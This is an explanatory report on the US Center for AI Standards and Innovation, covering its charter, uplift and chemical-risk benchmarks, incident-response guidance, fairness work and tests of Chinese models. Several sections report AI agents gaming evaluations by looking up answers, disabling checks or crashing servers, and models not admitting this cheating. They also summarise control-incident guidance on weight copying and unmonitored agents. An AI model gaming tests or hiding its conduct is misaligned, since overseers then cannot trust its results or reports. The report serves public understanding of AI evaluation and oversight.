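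Whitford (2025) offers a simpler explanation in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*. She wrote that Republicans disliked the word "safety" because they equated it with burdensome regulation and stifled innovation. If so, Lutnick was reacting mainly to the word's associations within his party rather than to AISI's record.

### Continuity or a change of purpose?

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the core mission had survived, and several reporters took a similar view. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called the primary role "more or less the same", and counted the office among several Biden-era AI activities that Trump had continued under different rhetoric. Whitford did not expect the office's work to change dramatically. Axios had heard much the same about the draft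 press release in May.

The charter supports them on testing. The voluntary agreements, the unclassified evaluations, the work with security agencies and the role as main contact all came from AISI, some of them word for word. Carson also welcomed the attention to both American and foreign models as a sign that the administration understood that innovation and security "must go hand in hand" (MacKenzie). Kelly had said nearly the same about innovation and safety a year earlier.

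Carson had reason to be generous, because his organization had campaigned to save the office, and congratulating the administration on keeping it was a good way to discourage it from changing its mind. His account also leaves out the instruction to fight foreign regulation, which is hard to describe as part of AISI's core mission.

Carvão became more critical within a month. On 4 June he found that the Center retained some of AISI's core objectives, and he called the emphasis on standards and cooperation with industry reassuring. His main reservation was whether security would be enough for a safe future. On 3 July, writing with Mizuki Yashiro and Shaurya Jeloka, he described a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competitiveness.

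The charter had not changed in the meantime. Carvão and colleagues based the harsher judgment largely on events around it: OpenAI's request for a "front door", the public comments they had analyzed, and a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which had just been removed from the budget bill before the bill advanced in the Senate. This is useful evidence of the administration's intentions but weaker evidence of the Center's mandate, since Congress's plans for state laws did not alter what federal testers could do.

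The case that the statement changed the mandate is strongest on competitiveness. Lutnick asked the Center to track international competition, secure American dominance in standards and resist foreign rules, which have little to do with finding out whether a model is dangerous. The claim about speed, that the administration wanted "streamlined approvals", is weaker because AISI had never approved anything.

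Their claim about long-term risk is partly right. AISI's founding documents left room for research on dangers that nobody could yet measure, and the Center's charter leaves much less. But AISI's published tests showed little focus on the long term. It spent most of its short existence testing for hacking and biological risks that worried people in 2024, and the Center kept both subjects.

AISI had no legal power to hold companies accountable, but it brought outsiders into its work through a consortium of about 280 members, including universities, civil society groups, AI companies, banks and health care firms. Kelly said their range of expertise would improve the tests and guidance. The charter mentions developers, private evaluators, industry and government agencies, but gives no role to universities or the public. It also does not require the Center to publish its results. These omissions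 did not bar the Center from consulting outsiders or publishing results, but they gave outsiders less to appeal to if the Center stopped consulting them.

Other reactions depended on what people had wanted from AISI. The technology companies' trade association ITI, which had lobbied for the institute in 2024, was pleased that voluntary testing would continue. Broadband Breakfast described the change as a turn toward national security and deregulation. That fairly describes the administration's AI policy, but AISI was already working on national security and had no regulations to remove. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed turning the Center into a larger body, "CAISI+", with a clear mandate on large-scale AI risks, which suggests that the existing charter did not provide one.

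The charter fits both Carson's account of the day-to-day testing and Carvão's account of the wider purpose, but it does not rank the six duties. The Center could have complied by spending nearly all its time on American frontier models, or nearly all of it on Chinese models and foreign regulation. Funding would do more than the charter's wording to settle the Center's priorities. Axios had made this point before the announcement, noting that the administration was proposing cuts at NIST. MacKenzie pointed out that the same budget plan would maintain funding for AI research. Courtney Lang of ITI urged the administration to work with Congress to give the Center and NIST enough resources, and Carvão wanted Congress to fund the Center permanently and write its mission into law after hearing from a wider range of people.

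## What does "demonstrable risks" cover, and what does it leave out?

The phrase comes from the second duty in the Center's charter, which requires the Center to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The charter published by NIST does not define "demonstrable". Because "such as" makes the three subjects examples, the Center can add others without a change to the text.

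A sensible reading is that a risk is "demonstrable" when testers can show by experiment that a model has an ability that would help cause the harm. The word can hardly mean that the harm has already happened, because biosecurity and chemical weapons would then probably fail a test that they pass under the charter. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine predictions about a future attack. It adds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack using AI as a credible concern.

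Lutnick did not say which risks he considered undemonstrable. The best clue is Kratsios's complaint a month later about "x-risk evals", which suggests that some officials did not want the Center to work on scenarios in which AI threatens humanity's survival. But Kratsios worked in the White House and wanted NIST to do less model testing of any kind, so his remarks are a poor guide to what the Commerce Department meant.

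The examples also omit nuclear and radiological weapons, which Biden's order had listed with chemical and biological ones. The omission probably matters little, because the Center leads only unclassified evaluations, and much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is classified. The charter also lists the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, as a partner.

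### How testers measure the three named risks

Cybersecurity risk is the easiest of the three to demonstrate because the test can closely resemble a real attack. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench requires an agent to exploit a known vulnerability in a server. An agent that succeeds has actually broken into a system, although a test server has no security staff watching it.

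Nobody can run the equivalent test for a chemical or biological weapon, so testers usually begin with questions, such as those in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. An AI developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares several models on the benchmark's chemistry questions. They answered between 58.6% and 78.2% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The report cautions that the benchmark does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation.

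A percentage of correct answers leaves out most of what determines the danger. The model might refuse a real request. The person asking might misunderstand the answer, lack the skill to use it, or already have been able to find the same information in a textbook. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, warned NIST in 2024 that people easily read too much into a model's success at a particular task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that testers specify the harm they are worried about, who would cause it and what tools that person already has. It then recommends identifying the obstacle that the model removes and how much faster, more reliable or easier to hide the attack becomes.

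Uplift studies come closer because they measure what people can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet on biology tasks that could all be done at a computer. The internet-only group shows how much people could have managed without AI. According to Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and university researchers, the novices with AI consistently did better than the internet-only group and beat trained experts on several of the benchmarks.

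Success on computer-based tasks does not guarantee success in a laboratory. In 2025 the organization Active Site ran an uplift study in a real laboratory and found that AI did not help the novices. The usual explanation was that they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and identified the models' often wrong advice as another cause. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

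The reanalysis shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. It does not establish that novices would succeed with today's models, because accurate advice is only a proxy for success in the lab. Finding out would require repeating the experiment. Mak and several SecureBio colleagues already see reason to worry. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Turner's review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), is mainly about the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and actual risk.

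Beam's developer used evidence from knowledge tests, agent tests, refusals and a study of human uplift. It concluded that the model's marginal contribution to biological weapons capability was "immaterial" compared with open-weight models already available. AISI recommended this marginal-risk reasoning in its draft on misuse, and it is sensible for a single release. It is weaker over many releases, because each new open-weight model can raise the baseline for the next, and many immaterial contributions could add up to a large increase in capability.

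### DualChem

The Center's fullest public example of a chemical test is DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. It was the first benchmark from the CRADA Scale had signed with AISI 20 months earlier. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The Center and other government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories.

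Many safety tests consist of openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize. DualChem has 600 questions that a graduate student could ask for honest reasons, but whose answers someone else could use to do harm. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemistry experts wrote the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design, purification and the management of chemical information. Scale keeps them private because models tend to do misleadingly well on tests they have already seen.

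Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. To measure uplift, the company also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks alone and about 48% with a model's help.

The models frequently identified a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. "We actually don't see this dependency," she told FedScoop. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

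A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a model will refuse a question just because it has flagged it as dangerous. But answering a flagged question isn't necessarily a failure. Scale deliberately chose questions that honest chemists might ask, and a model that refused them all would be useless to them. The lack of a relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying, because a good safeguard would block the most dangerous requests and allow the rest.

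DualChem provides much less evidence about whether anybody could make a chemical weapon. The participants only answered questions, while a real attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid getting caught. Sehwag told FedScoop the aim was to measure how much help a "novice" could get, but the participants had chemistry degrees, so their results may not apply to a person with no training.

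Sehwag also does not specify in the announcement whether the participants without AI could search the internet. If they couldn't, some of the 16-point gain may reflect information available through any search engine. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their comparison group internet access.

Sehwag also gives no score above which a model would count as dangerous, and Fenkell said that the government had to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. He offered to build similar tests for any subject the government cared about. Scale sells this kind of work, so it has a commercial reason to make the offer, but the offer is also practical for an office too small to write every test itself.

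### The draft guidance on uplift

In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI left uplift studies for the future. On 24 November 2026, the Center released draft guidance on them, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses instead of "AI". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes the document as an initial public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, so the final advice may differ.

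The Center had already drafted guidance on the cheaper method, automated testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on testing language models and agents, with comments due by 31 March 2026. It acknowledged that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". The two drafts match the order AISI had recommended to developers, which puts inexpensive automated tests first.

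Common methods would be especially useful for measuring uplift because the existing studies are hard to compare. Scale's participants in DualChem had chemistry degrees, Zhang and colleagues recruited novices, and Active Site had people work in a laboratory. Researchers must also decide what the comparison group may use, how long participants get, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Two honest teams could make these choices differently and report very different uplift from the same model. A company that wanted a reassuring result could give participants too little time to learn to use the model well.

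### Loss of control and deception

Biden's order had named a third danger, that a model might evade human control through deception. The charter's examples omit it, and the charter mentions covert behavior only in the duty about adversaries' systems. If "demonstrable" means that testers can show a risk in an experiment, "demonstrable risks" could still include deception by American models, but testers would need to produce the behavior and explain how it could endanger national security.

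In the charter, "demonstrable risks" limits only the Center's evaluations, not its first duty, which is to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The Center has published most of its work on misbehaving agents as research and guidance, so it has not had to decide whether loss of control is a demonstrable risk.

Some of this work began with a problem in the Center's own tests. In late 2025 the Center used an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. The two kinds are "solution contamination", in which the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't, and "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

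| Test | What the agents did | Runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs in real software | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the software would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench: exploiting known vulnerabilities | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

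The first three rates are too small to change a model's score much. The last, nearly one run in 20, is large enough to distort a comparison between two similar models. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of each test, closing loopholes and telling agents clearly what they may do.

The Center treats cheating by models as a measurement problem. On the background page of the full write-up, NIST explains that the Center did not try to work out whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules, because cheating makes the measurement bad either way. Someone worried about loss of control would be more interested in whether the model understood. NIST calls models' willingness to violate the spirit of their instructions "a separate and important issue" but does not discuss it further.

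The same page reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common tests to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. One likely source is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks and can also reward it for finding loopholes. If so, careful test design will keep cheating from distorting the scores, but it won't remove the models' tendency to cheat.

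### Planning for incidents

In 2026, the Center's work on incident response brought it closer to addressing loss of control of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked NIST to help include AI in the plans and standards that response teams use when systems fail. At a NIST workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction.

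Their examples of malfunction were broad, including reward hacking (the cheating described above, but during training), chatbots that encourage users' delusions, and failures in critical infrastructure. Raunak, from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, from the Center, suggested concentrating on harms to "national security and public safety". AISI had regularly paired the two, but the charter had dropped "public safety".

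The industry was wary of new obligations. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a group of leading AI developers, distinguished at the workshop between sharing information, reporting an incident to the government and responding to it. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns governments not to treat a reporting requirement as a substitute for the ability to respond, and advises against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Both points are reasonable, though the Forum's members would be the ones filing the reports.

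NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says more than 400 people took part in the workshop, and it announced a report on the workshop in November. By then NIST was describing the harms as arising from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST planned to update its guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and look into new resources for model developers.

In October the Center had already published guidance for developers with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), a trade report, notes that the guidance particularly emphasizes unreleased models and models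 with reduced safeguards.

The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not they affect anyone outside. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. An event does not count if the agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, because the hacker is the primary cause. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

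This definition separates loss of control from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, which need not involve hacking. An agent might move money without permission, contact outsiders or operate machinery in ways nobody authorized.

For prevention, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their contact with each other to stop "unauthorized coordination", and sending any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They advise developers to watch especially for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved, and to have a quick means of shutting the agent down and practice using it. Later practices cover preserving evidence, checking containment before restarting an agent, notifying the government and informing the public.

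Some of these precautions would have sounded like science fiction in a government security manual a few years earlier. Here they appear as extensions of familiar security work, beside references to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. This framing probably made them easier to publish under an administration that disliked talk of existential risk. It is also practical, because security teams already know how to limit access and run drills.

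The guidance doesn't measure how often control incidents happen or how likely a particular model is to cause one. Measuring either would be an evaluation, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" still applies to evaluations.

### Does waiting for a demonstration mean acting late?

Some dangers might not be convincingly demonstrated until they cause a disaster. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, raised a similar objection when it urged NIST to address threats from agents that AI companies use internally. It was particularly concerned about companies automating their own AI research. A company can use a new model on its own systems before releasing it, so a test at public release may come after the risky period has begun.

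In 2024, AISI tested how well Claude and o1 could improve other machine-learning models. The charter's examples do not include that ability. The Center may still test for it, but a manager deciding which tests to cut would find more support in the charter for keeping the chemistry questions than for keeping this test.

Building a test also takes time. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and AISI signed their agreement. If the Center started building a test only once everyone agreed that a danger was real, developers could release several generations of models before the test was ready.

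But such a small office cannot study every imaginable danger. Requiring a demonstration makes it choose risks on which evidence could change people's minds. A developer can dismiss an argument about a hypothetical AI takeover more easily than a record of its own model breaking into a server. Measurable results also help protect the Center from Lutnick's complaint that safety was a matter of opinion.

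The weakness of this reply is that what people can measure depends partly on which tests they have funded. Biological uplift was hard to demonstrate until researchers recruited novices and gave them tasks. If the Center funds tests only for risks that already have good tests, the list of demonstrable risks will change slowly.

Evidence from 2026 about agents breaking rules supports parts of both arguments. The UK institute tested three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models for cheating on hacking challenges. "Every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat," it wrote, according to CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

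Testers can therefore demonstrate this sort of misbehavior with the challenges they already use for cybersecurity, and a focus on measurable threats gives the Center no reason to ignore it. Cheating on a test falls far short of escaping human control, and it doesn't necessarily hurt anybody. But the models' failure to report it supports the objection. An evaluator who relied on their answers or written reasoning would have missed much of the cheating, so a lack of demonstrated risk may only mean that the test was too weak.

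The timing of the government's response also gives the objection some support. Biden's order named the evasion of human control as a danger in autumn 2023, three years before the October 2026 practices. The practices were still useful, but by then NIST, NSA and CISA already considered the behavior common and were telling developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

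The Center had noticed the cheating earlier, when the rates in its own records were below 5%. It studied the cheating as a flaw in its tests, while the UK institute studied it as a behavior worth measuring in its own right. The charter's wording would allow the Center to take the UK institute's approach.

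## What happened to the work on fairness and harmful content?

Under its charter, the Center has no duty to work on fairness (whether an AI system works equally well for different groups of people) or on harmful content, such as fake sexual images of real people. AISI had done little on fairness, but it had written about abusive imagery and other AI-generated media. Its guidance on those subjects stayed on NIST's website after Trump took office, but there is little sign that anyone continued the work. NIST intervened directly only once, in March 2025, when it removed fairness and safety from its agreement with AISI's outside research partners.

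### How much of this work AISI did

Elizabeth Kelly left most fairness work to other regulators a year before the renaming. In a July 2024 CSIS interview, she said existing regulators already had authority over AI use in lending and employment decisions, and that AISI was concentrating on the frontier models underlying such uses. Lending and hiring are the classic settings for complaints about unfair AI.

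Other parts of NIST had much more experience with fairness than the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) did. NIST had worked on bias in facial recognition for decades, according to Bloomberg Government. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, it found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. NIST also published the AI Risk Management Framework, which predates AISI, and a 2024 supplement on generative AI. AISI referred developers to both documents for risks that its own draft on misuse left out.

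AISI did more on harmful content than on fairness. NIST's first draft on misuse listed child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. When the CSIS interviewer asked Kelly what misuse the draft addressed, she began with synthetic depictions of events that never happened.

In the second draft, from January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) classed abusive imagery as a current harm and AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons as a potential future one, but it gave the weapons far more space. Chemical and biological misuse had a 16-page appendix and hacking had its own appendix, while abusive imagery had none. AISI also removed aiding "deception and obfuscation" from the list of misuses, where it had appeared in the first draft. AISI was therefore already concentrating on security before Trump returned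 to office.

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) is the fullest treatment of harmful content. Its cover names only NIST, but the law firm Baker McKenzie reports that AISI announced it on 20 November 2024 as its first guidance on the subject. It surveys two ways of tracing the origin of a picture, recording or text. The first is to record the origin when somebody makes or edits the content, in a watermark or in metadata attached to the file. The second is to examine the content afterward for those records or other traces of AI. NIST suggested combining a watermark, which is hard to remove as an image moves between platforms, with signed metadata, which can hold more information.

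A separate chapter on sexual abuse imagery discusses filtering such images out of training data, blocking prompts that ask for them, and checking a model's pictures before users see them. Investigators can also turn a confirmed image into a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets companies recognize copies. NIST said that researchers had not fully examined how well many of these techniques worked, and that most might be years from widespread use on phones. A label can also mislead people if somebody takes a genuine picture out of context.

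AISI also worked on synthetic content with other countries. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, its members announced more than $11 million for research on the subject, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* set priorities for further work.

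AISI's published tests of Claude and o1 did not cover fairness or abusive imagery. The renaming could end AISI's guidance on these subjects, but AISI had no published program for testing them.

### The March 2025 agreement

AISI's research consortium had grown to more than 290 members by December 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) lists five areas of work: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. Members worked with NIST under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which let NIST change the terms for all of them at once.

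NIST sent out a revised agreement in early March 2025, which Wired was the first to report. According to Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It told them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The trade publication Biometric Update describes the change more strongly, as an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from the partners' objectives. Smith's account is more specific, and deleting a term from a list of skills is much milder than forbidding researchers to work toward it.

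The new language came from the White House. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and named human flourishing and economic competitiveness among the goals of American dominance in AI. NIST was probably copying the president's wording, as agencies do after a change of government. That doesn't make the deletions routine, because an agency can add a new president's priorities without removing "AI safety" from an agreement with the AI Safety Institute's own partners.

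Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach NIST's scientists as well as their partners. She wrote that the directive raised questions about how Republican priorities could shape research at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

The effect on research is hard to judge because little about the consortium's work was public. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) criticizes NIST for having published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST did, however, publish a short account of the December 2024 meeting, at which members presented work on risk reporting, chemical and biological misuse, and safeguards. None of those presentations was about fairness, so the agreement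 may have removed a term for work that few members were doing.

### No ban in June, but new orders in July

In Lutnick's statement three months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce listed six duties without mentioning fairness, synthetic content or abusive imagery. The statement did not ban any of this work, whereas Britain had openly dropped bias from its own institute's work.

Abusive imagery would easily count as a "demonstrable" risk, since a tester can see whether a model produces it. It falls outside the Center's evaluations because the charter also limits them to capabilities that may threaten national security. The Center could perhaps still cover the subject in its AI security guidelines, for instance by advising developers on how to stop users from bypassing image filters.

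The administration's explicit instructions on fairness came in July 2025 and applied to NIST and federal buyers, not specifically to the Center. According to Brookings, the AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. On the same day, Trump signed an order against "ideological agendas" in AI that the government buys. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order barred agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias, which it defined as including diversity programs, critical race theory and "transgenderism".

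### What became of the documents

Kelly had expected to finish the guidance on misuse in 2024. AISI issued a second draft instead, and NIST still presented that draft as the current version in March 2026, a year after the comment period closed. The delay is only weak evidence that the new administration was hostile to work on abusive imagery, because the same document contains long appendices on weapons and hacking, which the administration said it cared about.

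The report on synthetic content was final when Trump took office, and it is still available from NIST. Kelly had also promised guidance identifying best practices for synthetic content, but the 2024 report is mostly a survey of available techniques. In December 2026, the recent items on NIST's AI news page included the Center's guidance on uplift and incident response but nothing on fairness or abusive imagery.

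By March 2026, the Center's stated priorities had moved away from fairness and harmful content. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the Center: the adoption of AI across the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

### The new consortium

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. The National (2026) began its report by noting that the name no longer included the word "safety". NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption.

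NIST kept most of its 2023 sentence on the consortium's purpose but deleted the qualifications. In the original notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST wanted members to find ways of measuring AI that would encourage its development and the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", especially for the most advanced systems. In the new notice, NIST (2026) wants measurements "to promote the development and use of AI".

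The consortium has six task groups. NIST did not publish a mapping between these groups and the five areas of 2024, so the last column of the table gives a rough one.

| Task group | What it does | Nearest area in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Drafts | Writes early drafts of testing standards for private standards bodies to develop | Evaluations |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Helps build tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts | Generative AI risk management |
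| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identifies gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation | Evaluations |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Looks for ways to reduce misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Red-teaming, in part |
| AI Documentation Cards | Produces templates for describing datasets, models and tests | Generative AI risk management, in part |
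| Chemical and Biological Security | Shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks | Model safety and security |

NIST describes only the chemical and biological group as a restart of an earlier group. Synthetic content, one of the five areas in 2024, no longer has its own group. The group on risks and impacts could study unequal performance, but NIST does not mention fairness in describing it.

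The words "bias" and "misinformation" still appear in the description of BENGAL, less than a year after the Action Plan told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework. The group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. False or slanted summaries are a real problem for analysts, but a different one from a biased program rejecting job applicants.

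The consortium seems to have been fairly inactive before the relaunch. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST said it expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August. It also said much of the previous work would continue, which is more reassuring than its May announcement, but outsiders have little to compare the new work with.

The amended agreement also allows members to describe their participation only in a fixed statement that NIST supplies, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI. Members can repost NIST's announcements, but NIST asks them to submit any planned op-ed for clearance and says it will take "appropriate action" if they go beyond the approved language. Agencies have an ordinary reason for such rules, because companies might use a research partnership to imply that the government endorses their products. But the rules also make it harder for a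 member to complain publicly that the consortium has neglected a subject.

### Was this a job for a security tester?

The practical case for dropping the work is that AISI had only about 30 employees and other offices were better placed to do it. Hiring a specialist in lending discrimination would have left less money for testing whether a model could help build a weapon. Testing whether models produce abusive imagery is also unusually hard. AISI itself gave generating intimate images without consent as an example of a realistic test that might be too unethical to run, and child sexual abuse material is illegal to possess.

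Critics also feared censorship. On 7 March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for all messages between AISI's staff and consortium members that contained "misinformation" or certain other terms. The request doesn't show that any improper messages existed. But the worry is reasonable, since a government office that advises companies on misinformation has to decide what is false, and the companies may want to please it.

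This worry applies much less to abusive imagery and unequal performance. Deciding whether a picture shows the abuse of a child doesn't require settling a political argument, and neither does counting how often a program misidentifies people in different groups, which NIST had been doing for decades. Smith's argument that bias is a scientific matter is strongest here. Error rates are also about as close as AI testing gets to what Lutnick wanted, which was standards in place of opinions.

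People disagree more about fairness when they have to decide what to do about a measured difference between groups. They may dispute whether a chatbot should mention race in an answer, or whether a hiring program should adjust for unequal schooling. A measurement agency can report how large the differences are, but it has no special authority on what to do about them.

The administration continued to judge what AI systems say. "Ideological bias" is harder to measure than a false match, and the July order defined partisan bias by naming ideas that Trump opposes. Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". The digital rights group EFF accused the White House of trying to "strong-arm" companies into adapting their models to its ideology, and added that developers had struggled with biased output for over a decade. The government is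 entitled to choose what it buys, so the order is milder than a general rule on speech. But companies that want federal contracts have a strong reason to comply, which is the same informal pressure that conservatives feared from AISI.

The Center later tested whether Chinese models repeated their government's narratives, which shows that it could measure slanted answers when officials wanted it to. It is therefore hard to argue that security testers lacked the skill to judge a model's output.

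### Who covers these harms now

Kelly said existing regulators would handle fairness. They still have laws against discrimination in lending and employment, but in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a group without proven intent. The order matters for AI because a hiring program can reject one group far more often than another without anyone intending it.

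Federal law covers abusive imagery better than it did in 2024. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025, two weeks before Lutnick renamed AISI. The House had passed it with only two votes against. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule, and the Justice Department prosecutes offenders.

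These powers apply mainly once somebody has published an image. AISI's guidance dealt with earlier steps, such as what a developer puts in the training data and whether the finished model will generate the image. Developers can still follow that guidance, but the Center has no stated duty to update it or test whether it works.

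## How does the Center assess Chinese AI models?

The Center usually downloads a Chinese model and runs the same tests on it as on rival American models. It published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. It found them months behind the best American models and generally easier to misuse, though some of its later results favored the Chinese developers. It published no finding of a backdoor.

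### Testing without permission

Assessing rival countries' AI became one of the Center's named duties in June 2025. A month later, the AI Action Plan directed it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The Center can test an open-weight Chinese model as soon as the weights are online, without asking the developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings recommended by Z.ai, the model's Beijing-based developer. To check its setup, the Center reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores.

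A developer therefore can't refuse access or give the testers a specially prepared version. But the Center examines only the model, so it learns nothing about the developer's own app, such as what filters the company has added or what it does with users' messages.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was an exception. The Center and the UK institute assessed it in July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They ran only some of their cybersecurity tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

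### The first DeepSeek evaluation

The Center published its first assessment on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and the Center built others with universities and federal agencies.

**Capability.** The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. NIST reported the largest gap in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The gap was much smaller elsewhere, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that is hawkish on China, noted that DeepSeek was nearly level with American models in science and mathematics.

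Some of GPT-5's lead in cybersecurity may have come from cheating. It scored 73.5% on the Cybench hacking challenges, against 40% for V3.1. The Center later searched its records and identified three instances in which GPT-5 had found a Cybench answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Since Cybench has 40 challenges, those three instances would explain at most 7.5 points of the 33.5-point gap.

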